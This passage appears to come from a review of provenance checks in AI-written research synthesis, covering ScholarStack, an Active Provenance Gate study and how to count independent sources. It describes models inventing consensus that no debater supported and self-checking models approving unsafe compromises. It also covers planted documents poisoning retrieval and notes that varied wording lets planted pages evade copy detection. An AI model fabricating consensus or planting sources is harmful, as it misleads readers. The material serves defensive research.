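*ScholarStack* (2026), a more recent attempt to prevent this loss, describes a system that turns scientific papers into a layered store of knowledge. The bottom layer holds individual statements, each with the conditions under which it applies, the location of the supporting sentence, and a note of whether it has been checked. Conclusions drawn from several papers cite these statements, each marked as supporting, opposing or limiting the conclusion.

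This design would preserve the hedges and disagreements that ordinary summaries often lose, but it would preserve a planted claim just as well. The system's designers are clear that a stored statement records what a source asserts and doesn't certify that it is true.

### A gate after the debate

Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, use links to sources to decide whether a system may publish an answer. Their Active Provenance Gate addresses cases where a model, asked to summarise an unresolved debate, invents a compromise that no debater supported.

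The gate combines the debate transcript, the retrieved evidence and the debaters' private notes into a fixed record. One model writes a summary, and a stronger model checks each sentence against the record. The score is

provenance fidelity = sentences that the record supports / all sentences.

The system publishes the summary only if the score is at least 0.95, so in a summary with fewer than 20 sentences, every sentence must have support. If the summary fails, the writer gets a list of the unsupported sentences and tries again, up to three attempts. If it still fails, the system publishes a divergence report listing the unresolved claims and the conflicting sources.

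Masłowski and Chudziak tested the gate on 90 simulated meetings of a crisis committee with a fixed budget:

| | High conflict | Low conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the first summary | 0.288 | 0.183 |
| Average score after the corrections | 0.617 | 0.586 |
| Runs that ended in a divergence report | 75% | 60% |

The corrections helped, but most summaries still failed. The first scores were probably low partly because the prompts pushed the writer towards a consensus and gave it no option to say that there was none. Letting the writer report disagreement from the start might have achieved some of the same improvement with less work.

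The choice of checker mattered a great deal. When the same inexpensive model both wrote and checked the summaries, it approved unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time. The stronger checker rejected 63.3% of the summaries that tried to reconcile incompatible positions and let the rest through. There was no human standard for these scores, and the researchers acknowledge that using an AI checker to measure the gate's success is partly circular.

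Thirty-three people also compared two pairs of reports. In the case with no possible compromise, 75.8% judged the gate's report more faithful to the evidence, and their average trust in it was 3.27 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for the invented compromise. The group was small and mostly students and graduates in technical subjects, but the result suggests that readers can accept an answer that reports disagreement.

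In a tree, a gate like this could help with contested claims, because a node that received both a planted claim and the evidence against it would be less likely to pass on only one side. When a summary failed the gate, the node would need to send a divergence report upwards in its place, because the tree would rarely finish if every failure stopped it.

The gate can't correct for a misleading record, because it checks only whether the record supports a sentence and never compares the record with the outside world. Masłowski and Chudziak state this limit. Once a debater retrieves a planted document, the document becomes part of the record, and a sentence that accurately repeats its claim gets the top score. The transcript is also part of the record, so the checker might accept a sentence because a debater said it.

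### Correct citations and independent sources

Ordinary citation checks have the same weakness. They test whether the cited document contains what the report claims, and a planted document does. Such checks are still useful because models often cite sources that don't support their statements. Luo and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which citations fully supported only about half of the sentences written by AI search engines. But raising that share would make reports more faithful to planted documents as well as genuine ones.

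Asking for a second source is a natural next step, but it helps only if that source had its own way of finding out. Three news articles based on one press release provide one piece of evidence between them. So do twenty fake reviews by the same person. Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If n measurements each have a correlation of ρ with every other, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

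independent ones. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8, and adding more could never bring the total above 2. Nobody can read ρ off a set of web pages, so the formula shows only how quickly repetition loses its value.

To estimate independence, a system would need information on who wrote each document, who controls the site, which documents copied from others, and what original data each one relies on. Dates and shared wording can reveal copying, and a trial register can show whether a trial existed before anyone wrote about it. Ownership is harder to establish, and a model can avoid shared wording by writing every planted page differently. The test of provenance tagging showed that counting websites is no substitute for this information.

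Layered synthesis makes counting sources even harder. If two summaries each give a count of three sources for a claim, the next node might add these up to six, although both summaries could rely on the same original study. Each summary therefore needs to include the identities of the original sources along with the count. A program should copy those identities from layer to layer, because a model might shorten or drop them when it rewrites the text.

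The report can then keep a claim with only one known origin and label it as such. This preserves genuine new findings that a majority vote would discard, and the label gives readers a reason to open the source before relying on the claim.
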